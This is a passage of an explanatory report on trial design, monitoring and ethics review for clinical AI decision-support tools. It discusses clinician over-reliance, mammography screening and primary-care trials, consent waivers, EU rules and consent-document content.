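The Kenyan team planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. With that design effect, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 randomised individually. Reliance probably varies more between clinicians than treatment failure does, since some may follow nearly all of the tool's advice and others almost none. In the example with 40 decisions, if ten clinicians made four each and the correlation was 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6 and the interval would widen to between 12% and 48%.

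Randomising whole hospitals prevents colleagues in different groups from influencing each other, but these trials usually include few hospitals, which differ greatly. A crossover trial reduces this problem because each hospital works both with and without the tool. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, give the example of 50 intensive care units that used one of two stomach-protecting drugs for six months and then switched to the other. They warn about carryover, in which the effect of one period persists into the next. Some trials leave a gap between periods to let it fade. For a decision tool, carryover could include new knowledge or lost skill, and nobody knows how long the gap would need to be.

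### An unaided phase after exposure

Carryover is also worth measuring for its own sake, because it shows whether clinicians work differently after they have used a tool. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, every endoscopist used AI, so any later effect of AI was hard to separate from the effect of practice. Three groups of hospitals would solve this:

| Hospitals | First period | Second period |
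|---|---|---|
| Group A | No tool | No tool |
| Group B | No tool | Tool |
| Group C | Tool | No tool |

In the second period, groups A and C both work without the tool under the same seasonal and staffing conditions, but only group C has used it before. If group C does worse than A, exposure to the tool has probably reduced unaided performance. Comparing B with A shows how much the tool helps clinicians whose unaided performance it has not already affected. Measuring unaided performance again some months later could distinguish a brief lapse in attention from lasting deskilling.

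### Recording a judgement before the advice

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied German breast screening, where radiologists' first judgements were recorded in real care, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use viewing software with AI. If the radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

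Alerts appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists had initially judged all of these images unsuspicious, so the 204 diagnoses are strong evidence of useful reliance. Of the 873 accepted alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, 536 did not lead to a recall. Suspicious findings go to a meeting of radiologists before a woman is recalled, which limited the harm of accepting a false alarm. To measure how often radiologists wrongly rejected an alert, researchers would have to follow the women with the 1,156 rejected alerts to see who later developed cancer.

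The software also labelled some mammograms "normal" before the radiologist had read them, and here there was no first judgement. But the AI had analysed everyone's images, including those of women whose radiologists did not use it, so the groups can be compared:

| Mammograms the AI labelled normal | Radiologist saw the label | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
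| Sent to a meeting of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

(In some examinations in the first group, only one of the two radiologists used the software.)

Radiologists found fewer of these cancers when they could see the software's "normal" label, as one would expect if the label discouraged them from searching. But they did not send fewer cases to a meeting, and the difference in cancers found could largely be due to chance. The radiologists also chose when to use the software and may have preferred it for easy images. If its use had been randomly assigned, the same comparison would have fairly tested whether the label caused omission errors.

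Asking clinicians to record a judgement before they see the system's advice can itself change their decisions, so a trial could ask for one in only a random fifth of patients. Researchers could use those cases to measure how often clinicians change their decisions after seeing the advice, and compare them with the remaining cases to see whether the request altered care.

### Having the tool and following it

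Comparing randomised groups measures the effect of having a tool. The effect of following it is different, because clinicians reject some of the advice. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians rejected it may seem an obvious way to measure this, but it can be badly misleading:

| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |
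| Tool, advice followed | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Tool, advice rejected | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Tool, everyone | 1,000 | 820 (82%) |

Having the tool raised recovery by only two percentage points, although following the advice seems to raise it by 20. Clinicians may have followed the advice for straightforward patients, who were likely to recover anyway. If the tool made no difference to the 400 patients whose clinicians rejected its advice, the whole gain came from the other 600, and following the advice raised their recovery by about 3.3 points (2 ÷ 0.6). That assumption can fail, for instance if an alert prompts a clinician to examine the patient again before rejecting it.

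The 3.3-point figure also averages the effects of right and wrong advice, so it could combine a large benefit from right advice with a smaller harm from wrong advice. To separate the two, researchers still have to identify the wrong recommendations, then compare cases where clinicians saw them with cases where clinicians did not.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in their randomly assigned group, whatever their clinicians did. A per-protocol analysis, which van der Zaag and colleagues plan to use, leaves out patients whose care departed from the protocol. If a trial counts overrides as departures, the per-protocol analysis excludes the patients for whom clinicians thought the tool was wrong.

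### A good result in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until they chose to show them. They were instructed to do this only at the end of their reading.

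| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The difference in their rate could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18%.

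This is good evidence that the AI-supported procedure works at least as well as standard screening on these measures. Any over-reliance did not cancel out the benefit. The results also make it very unlikely that radiologists deferred wholesale to high scores. The AI was set to give about a tenth of women, or roughly 5,300, a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 and raised hardly any more false alarms than the comparison group. Some deference came from the protocol, because radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

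The overall result does not reveal whether low scores led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. The totals below match the percentages in MASAI, but the division by score is invented:

| | Cancers with high AI scores | Cancers with low AI scores | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 280 of 360 | 30 of 60 | 310 of 420 (73.8%) |
| Found with AI | 320 of 360 | 18 of 60 | 338 of 420 (80.5%) |

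Here the AI procedure finds 28 more cancers overall but misses 12 low-score cancers that standard screening would have caught. Researchers could test for such misses by running the AI on the comparison group's stored mammograms, which the AI did not analyse during the trial. They could not attribute all 12 misses to readers deferring to the score, because women with low scores had one reader and the comparison group had two. A third group, in which every woman had an AI score and two readers, would separate the effect of the score from the effect of losing the second reader.

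A second limitation of MASAI as a study of reliance is that the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which one. This balanced skill between the groups, but if using AI made radiologists less attentive on days they read without it, detection in the comparison group would have fallen too. Measuring their unaided detection before the trial would have helped to test this. Sánchez also notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

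Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept radiologists from deferring to the AI while they read mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and the AI judged each mammogram separately, with the AI's result hidden from the radiologists. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. Radiologists could then defer to the AI only in the discussion, where researchers can study deference more easily. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been better, or the radiologists may have been more sceptical of them and recalled only the most convincing, in which case they may also have dismissed some real cancers.

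### No clear difference in primary care

In the Kenyan trial, the language model checked what clinical officers entered in the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice they could ignore. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harmful errors. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the 16 clinics.

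The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Very different patterns of reliance could produce that estimate. One tool's good advice might prevent six failures while its wrong advice causes one, and another tool's good advice might prevent 12 while its wrong advice causes seven. The overall results would look the same, but the second tool would need much stronger protection against over-reliance.

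Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the AI issued when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore had at most 42 chances to follow unsafe or inappropriate advice from these alerts, about as few as in the sample-size example.

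Clinical officers rejected good advice more often than they accepted neutral or poor advice. Only 82 recommendations were neutral or poor, so at least 150 of the 232 they rejected were good. The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. At least 289 of those involved partial acceptance, because only 427 decisions were full acceptances or complete rejections. A trial that counted partial acceptance as success would have missed many of the unjustified decisions.

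A clinical officer who sees a green signal may stop looking for mistakes, so omission errors would be more likely to follow green signals than red ones. Studying only red alerts would therefore miss some over-reliance. To find these errors, reviewers would need a random sample of consultations with green signals and similar consultations from the comparison group in which the AI ran silently.

The trial also found that clinical notes were better with AI. For example, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher. But clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note may reflect better reasoning or only acceptance of the AI's text. Researchers could record which passages came from the AI and check whether clinicians corrected the mistakes in them.

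### Monitoring overrides and stopping a trial

Trials often have an independent safety board that reviews results as they arrive. In the Kenya trial, the board reviewed results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the AI proved effective, because it advised clinicians and did not manage patients itself. That reasoning is weak if clinicians defer heavily to the AI, since advice they rarely question can affect patients almost as directly as an automatic decision.

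Over-reliance can take a long time to show up in mortality data. The board in the Dutch blood culture trial will review mortality after 2,850 patients. If the groups are equal in size and 7.6% of the comparison group die, as the planners expect, the other group would need about 28 more deaths than the comparison group before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. The board may act sooner on other evidence, but comparing deaths alone could miss serious harm.

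Monitoring reliance could give an earlier warning. Each week, reviewers could assess a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations, and immediately examine any that seemed dangerous. The study team might pause the trial for a closer look if clinicians followed at least three of the first five dangerous errors. With so few errors, such a rule would be unreliable:

| True rate of following dangerous errors | Chance that the rule pauses the trial |
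|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 68% |

A false alarm causes only a short delay, so the rule may still be worthwhile for prompting a review, but it would be a poor reason to end a trial permanently.

A fall in the override rate from 20% to 5% could mean that clinicians have stopped checking the tool's recommendations, that the tool has improved, or that clinicians have learned when to trust it. The study team should therefore review individual cases when the rate changes suddenly. Stopping a trial early because the tool seems beneficial makes over-reliance harder to study, since a shorter trial contains fewer wrong recommendations.

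### What researchers should report

Three guidelines cover how researchers should describe people's use of a tool. DECIDE-AI applies to small, early studies in live care, SPIRIT-AI to trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI to the results of randomised trials.

The DECIDE-AI guideline has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, according to The Publication Plan (2022). They include how the tool fits into care, who used it, how they became familiar with it, and how they interacted with it. These details affect how far a result applies elsewhere. For example, if specialists practised with a tool for two weeks before a study, the results may not hold for junior doctors who receive it on their first day.

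*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists these items for SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI: the inputs the tool needs, its place in the workflow, how people and the AI interact, how errors are handled, and how the tool is updated. Updates matter because a new version may make different mistakes from the ones clinicians have learned to catch. McKenzie and colleagues also ask researchers running crossover trials of hospitals to report any gap between periods and to consider carryover.

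Besides describing how clinicians interacted with the system, researchers should report how many recommendations experts checked, how those recommendations were chosen, how many were wrong, and in how many of those cases the clinician would have been right without the system. Readers need these numbers to judge reliance. Researchers should give counts as well as percentages, because in a trial of 1,000 patients, a reader who sees "12 of 40" will treat the result more cautiously than one who sees only "30%".

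## Ethics review and informed consent

A trial of decision support can put patients and clinicians at risk. A patient may receive the wrong treatment because a clinician followed wrong advice, and the researchers may then have a record of the clinician's mistakes. An ethics committee has to decide who counts as a research participant before it can decide whose consent the researchers need.

### Who the participants are

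Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct*, give four criteria for identifying participants in trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospitals or clinics. A person is a participant if researchers do at least one of the following: direct an intervention at them, deliberately alter their surroundings, interact with them to collect data, or obtain identifiable private information about them.

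| Study | Clinicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with fictional cases | Participants | None |
| Trial of advice shown to doctors, using identifiable records | Participants | Participants |
| The same trial, using anonymised records | Participants | Disputed |
| Drug trial that uses AIM-NASH | Participants if researchers study their scoring | Participants |

Whether patients become research participants when a trial trains their doctor is disputed, and the answer depends on what the doctor's duty to them can guarantee. Weijer and colleagues argue that the training alone does not make patients participants, because the doctor must still act in their best interests. McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, apply this argument to a trial that trained birth attendants in Argentina and Uruguay. They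 conclude that the attendants were research subjects and the women giving birth were not.

The argument works less well for decision support. Automation bias affects a doctor's judgement, so even a loyal doctor can follow wrong advice. Decision support also makes a recommendation about a particular patient, whereas training gives a doctor general knowledge. A committee therefore has good reason to treat those patients as participants. It may be able to waive consent, but it would first have to assess the risk to the patients.

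The two papers also differ on whether people in the comparison group are research subjects. McRae and colleagues did not count birth attendants in the comparison hospitals as subjects, because nobody had intervened on them. The Ottawa Statement, published a year later, counts people in the comparison group as participants whenever their counterparts in the intervention group are, because going without the intervention can affect them too.

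Clinicians who are research participants must give consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. Weijer and colleagues say that the consent discussion should cover risks to their careers, including the risk that the study will detect negligence or incompetence. Research on reliance carries this risk because it can reveal which doctors gave up a correct diagnosis. Researchers should keep such data confidential unless they have a duty to report a problem to a licensing body.

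A hospital director can allow the hospital to join a trial but cannot consent on behalf of its staff or patients. Weijer and colleagues also ask committees to take special care with people whose position makes it hard to refuse. A trainee may feel unable to turn down a study run by the head of department, so someone outside the department could recruit participants and keep the names of those who refuse confidential.

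Some ethicists have argued that health professionals have a duty to take part in research, because refusing denies their patients the possible benefits. McRae and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether the intervention works, and that the trial withholds it from the comparison group. They accept a general duty to support research, but not an enforceable duty to take part in a particular study.

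### Seeded errors and debriefing

If researchers tell clinicians that three of six recommendations contain planted errors, they will mostly learn how well clinicians can search for errors. The researchers in the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan therefore did not mention the errors. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues went further, because the radiologists believed the simulated suggestions came from a real AI system.

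When full information would change participants' behaviour, McRae and colleagues recommend altering the consent process by leaving out some details, rather than dropping consent altogether. Researchers should first give the ethics committee compelling evidence that full disclosure would make the results practically uninterpretable.

| What clinicians hear beforehand | Effect on their consent | Likely effect on the experiment |
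|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | They cannot consider whether they mind being misled | Least extra caution |
| "The advice may be wrong" | They know about the risk of errors but not that researchers planted them | A little extra caution |
| "We will keep some details about the advice from you until the end" | They agree to be kept unaware | Some suspicion |
| "We planted errors in three of the six cases" | They know everything relevant | Much more checking |

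Telling clinicians that the researchers will withhold some details is usually the best compromise. US rules already require something similar for brief, harmless behavioural experiments, which they exempt from most requirements. If the researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. It also excludes experiments that participants are likely to find embarrassing, which might rule out a study in which doctors learn that they approved a fatal dose.

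Debriefing means explaining afterwards what the researchers withheld. After a study with deliberately planted errors, clinicians need to know which recommendations were wrong, what the right answers were and why the researchers hid the errors. Otherwise a physician who accepted an invented fact about a drug might act on it when treating a real patient. The researchers could also let clinicians withdraw their data after learning the study's purpose.

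A poor debriefing could cause under-reliance. A clinician who hears that half of the study's recommendations were wrong may distrust the real tool, even if it is wrong for only 5% of patients, so researchers should give the real tool's error rate or say that they don't know it. Clinicians who learn about the errors may also tell colleagues who have yet to take part, so researchers could correct dangerous information immediately and explain the rest when everyone has finished.

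### When a committee may waive consent

Weijer and colleagues allow a waiver of consent when the research would not be feasible without one and taking part poses no more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when it is no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical examination. Randomising hospitals instead of patients does not remove the need for consent.

The US rules that McRae and colleagues describe also require that a waiver of consent not harm participants' rights or welfare, and that researchers give participants relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. Under a later revision, researchers who use identifiable data must also show that they could not practicably do the study without it.

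McRae and colleagues argue that a study posing more than minimal risk cannot ethically go ahead without consent, even when consent is impossible to obtain. Research exposes people to risk partly for the benefit of others, and by consenting, people adopt that purpose as their own. Without their consent, such a study would use them merely as a means.

A waiver of consent may cover only part of a study. A hospital might be unable to ask every patient to consent to an alert, but it could still ask those researchers want to interview. Posters and leaflets can tell people a study is under way, but a patient who does not object may not have seen them.

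In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial published in 2024, the researchers emailed all prescribers about the alerts and let them opt out at any time. The paper calls this email and opt-out informed consent, but McRae and colleagues would call it an alteration of consent, since prescribers who never read the email also took part. An independent board reviewed harm to patients within 30 days of an alert.

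### Advice that clinicians are free to ignore

McKenzie and colleagues ask researchers to report who gave consent, when and for what, and to justify any waiver. Their example comes from *Best Practice Alerts Informed by Inpatient Opioid Intake to Reduce Opioid Prescribing* (Rolfzen, Wick and colleagues, 2023). Four Colorado hospitals alternated between periods with and without an alert, which appeared when a doctor tried to prescribe more opioid painkillers at discharge than the patient's recent use suggested. The study covered 21,689 discharges. The researchers obtained a waiver of consent for both the prescribers, who were the primary subjects, and the patients, who were secondary subjects.

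The researchers gave four reasons for not asking prescribers for consent: the alert supplemented standard care, prescribers did not have to respond, harm was unlikely, and the alert might help. None of these concerns feasibility, the other condition in the Ottawa Statement. The researchers could probably have met that condition, since asking more than 1,000 prescribers for consent would have been difficult and would have drawn their attention to the alert.

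Prescribers' freedom to ignore an alert is weak evidence that the alert is safe. The researchers hoped prescribers would follow the opioid alert, and considered a one-third reduction in opioids meaningful. A change in prescribing large enough to help patients can also leave some of them in pain. Automation bias makes this more likely, because clinicians may accept advice even when they are free to reject it.

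A committee can estimate the risk more directly. In the earlier example of a tool used for 1,000 patients, clinicians replaced 12 of 40 right answers with the tool's wrong ones. If one in ten such mistakes causes serious harm, about 1.2 patients per 1,000 are seriously harmed. If the advice were binding, the figure would be four. Making the advice optional removes 70% of the risk in this example, but the remaining risk may be more than minimal.

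The waiver for the opioid alert was probably reasonable for other reasons. The alert followed a simple rule, the prescriber knew the patient, and a patient in pain could ask for another prescription. The alert did not significantly change the amount prescribed. Within 28 days, 19% of patients discharged while the alert was active received another prescription, compared with 17% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A tool that advised against a scan for a possible brain bleed would be just as optional, but a mistake would be much harder to correct.

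### The kidney-injury alert trial

An older trial shows how hard it can be to predict the risk of an alert. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule-based alert at six US hospitals. The alert appeared when a blood test suggested that a patient's kidney function had suddenly worsened. The researchers randomised 6,030 patients, and for half of them the alert ran without being shown to clinicians.

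The ethics committees classed the trial as minimal risk and waived consent. They considered the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and telling patients in the comparison group about their kidney injury would have undermined the comparison. The alert linked to suggested tests, which the researchers had limited to low-risk procedures, and it did not suggest intravenous fluids.

| | With alert | Without alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
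|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Death, four teaching hospitals | – | – | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

The alert made no clear difference overall. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the comparison group, which was almost the same size.

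The alert may not have caused those deaths. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also found no change in care that explained the deaths. Over-reliance in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation, because the alert reported a real change in a blood test. If the alert did cause harm, it was probably through what clinicians did next. Across all six hospitals, 38.4% of patients with the alert received an order for intravenous fluids within a day, compared with 34.8% of the others, even though the alert did not suggest fluids.

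Although the trial is therefore only weak evidence that kidney alerts kill patients, it is good evidence that a committee cannot assume an advisory alert is harmless. The alert's limited recommendations did not restrict how clinicians responded. The safety board reviewed the results four times but did not analyze the hospitals separately, so it could easily have missed a problem at two small ones. In an article by Coons, lead researcher Perry Wilson describes a later study with an interim safety analysis specifically for non-teaching hospitals.

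Later research has not settled whether these alerts are safe. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths. They were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but more dialysis.

Trials of electronic alerts may become impossible if they pose more than minimal risk. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, had a waiver of consent partly because asking for consent would itself have acted as an alert. Wilson (2021), in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials*, points out the odd result that a hospital could switch on an alert for every patient without any real oversight, but researchers could not test it rigorously.

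Monach and Branch-Elliman (2021) criticize ethics committees for confusing the risks of an intervention with the risks of taking part in research. If a hospital already uses an alert, a trial that switches it off for a random half of patients may add little risk. Their criticism is much weaker for a new AI tool that patients would encounter only because of the study, since the tool's mistakes are then a risk of taking part.

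Some hospitals could avoid the problem by asking patients on admission to consent to tests of computer alerts about common complications. Asking then would not reveal a diagnosis, though many patients would be too ill to answer. For studies that still need a waiver, monitoring each hospital separately and setting clear rules for pausing the trial would reduce the risk but would not prove that it is minimal.

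### What the MRCT Center asks reviewers

The MRCT Center wrote its 2025 framework with WCG, a company that runs ethics review boards. Besides naming over-reliance as a danger, it asks committees to check for safeguards, such as rules for when people should intervene. It also asks researchers to assess possible harm to the tool's users as well as to participants. Its five questions on human agency and oversight do not specify what evidence would answer them, but the study designs already described offer some possibilities:

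| Question, in short | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Will a person decide before the AI's output changes anything? | The protocol's rule for disagreements |
| How might the output influence a professional's decisions? | A simulation with seeded errors |
| What protects human judgement in critical decisions? | A record of the clinician's judgement before the advice appears |
| What are the expected benefits and risks in this setting? | Error rates from a silent trial in similar patients |
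| What training will staff receive? | A test of whether trained staff catch the tool's mistakes |

Without such evidence, researchers could answer the questions by promising that a doctor will review every output. AIM-NASH would meet that standard, even though its workflow requires pathologists to accept some scores they disagree with. The questions also do not cover under-reliance, so a committee could add one about how often clinicians reject correct advice from the tool.

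The MRCT Center asks whether the use of AI warrants seeking participants' consent even when a study qualifies for a waiver, and what a reasonable person would want to know. It also asks whether researchers may sometimes leave the AI unmentioned, for example when a fixed algorithm is part of a device and the study does not modify it. Leaving it unmentioned may be sensible for software that sharpens an image, but it is harder to defend for software that determines whether someone can join a trial.

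According to the MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research*, the group's new project in 2026 concerns AI that helps run research, for instance by recruiting participants or analysing data. It does not take these questions further. Its task force first met in February, and the milestones listed up to May include an article on recruitment but no finished guidance, so the 2025 framework remains the relevant one for decision support.

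### Consent to testing in the EU

The EU AI Act has its own consent rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. Under Article 61, participants must be told the purpose of the test, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. They must also be told that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's predictions or recommendations to be reversed or disregarded.

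The right to have a system's recommendation disregarded could protect patients from over-reliance, but they cannot exercise that right if they hear only the doctor's conclusion and do not know that the system made a recommendation.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's testing rules cover the uses of AI that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and leave tests of medical devices to device law. Most diagnostic software counts as a medical device, so a trial of it would usually be a clinical investigation under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The Regulation requires an interview with a qualified member of the research team, information about alternative treatments, and a check that the participant has understood. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's testing rules to products with their own safety laws, so investigators need to check the amended Act as well as device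 law.

Neither the AI Act nor the device regulation has a general exception for minimal-risk studies like the US waiver, which could be a serious obstacle in emergencies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, but its only exception to consent is for law enforcement. Someone calling about a collapsed parent has no time to read about a test. The device regulation is more flexible because it lets investigators seek consent after an emergency intervention has begun, under strict conditions.

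### What consent documents leave out

Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined how researchers describe AI to participants. They analysed the consent documents of 114 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the only registry they found that makes such documents public.

| Finding | Documents |
|---|---|
| Did not disclose the AI's type or use | 66 (58%) |
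| Stated that there were no additional risks | 42 (36.8%) |
| Did not mention risks at all | 21 (18.4%) |
| Mentioned risks to clinical or physical safety | 21 (18.4%) |
| Mentioned operational or technical risks | 3 (2.6%) |
| Met the standards for both length and readability | 16 (14%) |

The 58% combines two omissions that are not equally important. Few patients need to know whether a program is a convolutional neural network, but most would want to know whether it helps choose their treatment. The paper does not say how many documents left out only the technical type. The figure of three for technical risks may be more worrying, because that category would probably include a warning that the software can fail. Some researchers may have listed that warning under clinical safety, however.

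Su and colleagues propose minimum requirements in five areas. Their text counts 15 requirements, but the checklist contains 17.

| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The AI | State its type, role and autonomy, any departure from standard care, and how patients will interact with it |
| Risks and benefits | Give clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks as much prominence as benefits, put the benefits in context, and describe uncertainties and monitoring |
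| Readability | Use at most 15,000 characters and simple language, include a tested visual aid, and offer a layered or interactive version if feasible |
| Data | Explain what data researchers collect and who can see them, what happens after withdrawal, possible future uses, and legal protections |
| Continuing support | Tell participants about changes to the AI, offer several ways to ask questions, and train staff to explain it |

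The readability standard is a score of 13 or less on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of education a reader needs. A score of 13 is university level, so a document that meets the standard may still be too hard for many patients. That score corresponds to about three words of three or more syllables per sentence. The limit for high-risk trials is 10, or about one and a half such words per sentence.

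Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, reviewed the requirements and gave the lowest ratings to those on readability. None of the requirements mentions that a clinician may wrongly follow the AI. A consent document could describe the algorithm's error rate and the doctor's supervision and still leave the patient believing that the doctor will catch every error.

The study has other limits. Patients may have received a different version of the document from the one in the registry, or heard more in conversation, which can make up for a poor document. The researchers also did not test what anyone understood, and a document that names the AI and its risks may still fail to inform patients.

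### What a participant could be told

A short statement could cover the missing points. This example is for an invented trial of a program that reads chest scans:

> We are testing a computer program that reads chest scans and suggests what may be wrong. We do not yet know whether it helps patients. A computer will choose by chance whether your doctor sees the program's advice. Either way, your doctor makes the decisions about your care. On past scans, the program was wrong for about 5 people in every 100. We know less about how well it works for people over 80. Your doctor may follow the program when it is wrong, or ignore it when it is right. Our tests suggest that it would help doctors avoid a mistake for about 7 people in every 100 and lead them into a mistake for about 1 in every 100. You can ask your doctor what the program suggested and whether they agreed. You do not have to join.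 If you say no, you will get the usual care, and your doctor will not see the program's advice.

The statement has fewer than 1,000 characters, less than a fifteenth of the length that Su and colleagues allow. Its figures come from the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which doctors avoid 70 mistakes by accepting half of the program's 140 useful corrections and make 12 new mistakes by following wrong advice.

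Real figures would be less certain. With data from only 40 decisions, the number of new mistakes could plausibly range from about 6 to 18 per 1,000 patients. Researchers who have no such figures should say that they do not know how often doctors follow the program when it is wrong, which is more informative than promising that a doctor will check everything.

Researchers would also have to change the statement to fit the protocol. In a MASH trial, it would be misleading to say that the pathologist makes the decision. It would be more accurate to say, "If the program and the specialist differ by one point, we use the program's score." Someone who objects to this may have to stay out of the trial, and the statement should say whether they can get care elsewhere without the program. If the hospital already uses the program for everyone, they can't avoid it by refusing to join the study.

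### Checking understanding and renewing consent

The MRCT Center wants researchers to check whether participants have understood the explanation. Yes-or-no questions are a poor test, because someone who guesses on four of them has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. Asking people to explain the study in their own words reveals more. Useful questions include who makes the final decision, what could happen if the program is wrong, and what care they would receive if they refused. Asking why the computer chooses by chance could reveal therapeutic misconception.

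If someone answers a comprehension question wrongly, researchers should explain the point more clearly before they consider excluding that person. Excluding everyone who fails at first could leave the trial with unusually well-educated participants, who may also be more willing to question their doctors.

Consent can also become outdated when the software changes. The MRCT Center asks researchers to decide in advance which changes require another ethics review. Participants don't need to sign a new form after every update, and the response could depend on what has changed:

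| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A new screen layout | Record it, and check whether clinicians use the advice differently |
| A new version with different errors | Ask the committee to review it, and tell participants if their risk may have changed |
| Optional advice becomes binding | Ask participants for consent again |
| Researchers find that past advice was wrong | Contact the patients whose care it may have affected |

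Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether an update matters, because an update can improve it while making the program more dangerous for some patients. For example, a new version might reduce total errors from 5% to 4% but double missed cancers from 1% to 2%.

Software can also help with consent. Su and colleagues suggest using chatbots to answer participants' questions, and the MRCT Center lists drafting consent forms with language models among the uses that need human oversight. A patient could ask a chatbot the same question several times without embarrassment. But lay people often cannot recognise a language model's wrong answers, so a patient might over-rely on the chatbot when deciding whether to let another AI system advise the doctor.

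Researchers could test the chatbot beforehand with questions that the approved form answers, such as whether care without the program is available. They could also review its conversations and give participants an easy way to reach a person. If a language model simplifies the form, someone should check that the new version still includes every risk in the original, since the model may have shortened a sentence by leaving out a warning.

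### Why disclosure cannot correct a clinician's deference

Consent can make it fair to expose someone to a risk, but it does not reduce the risk. In the chest-scan example, doctors would make about 12 new mistakes per 1,000 patients even if every patient had read and understood the statement. Patients learn about the risk before the scan, when nobody knows which recommendations will be wrong, and most could not recognise a wrong one afterwards.

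A well-informed patient might occasionally help by asking, "What would you have thought without the program?" A doctor who has already formed a judgement can answer, and one who has not may look at the scan again. But a doctor who has seen the program's advice may sincerely believe they would have reached the same conclusion alone. It would also be unfair to make patients responsible for catching such mistakes, especially patients who are very ill or afraid of annoying their doctor.

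Telling the clinician about the risk is more direct, but warnings and training do not reliably prevent over-reliance. A committee worried about deference should therefore ask for changes to the study as well as to the consent form. It could require a simulation with seeded errors before the first patient joins, a second opinion for decisions that are hard to reverse, and regular expert review of the advice clinicians accept.
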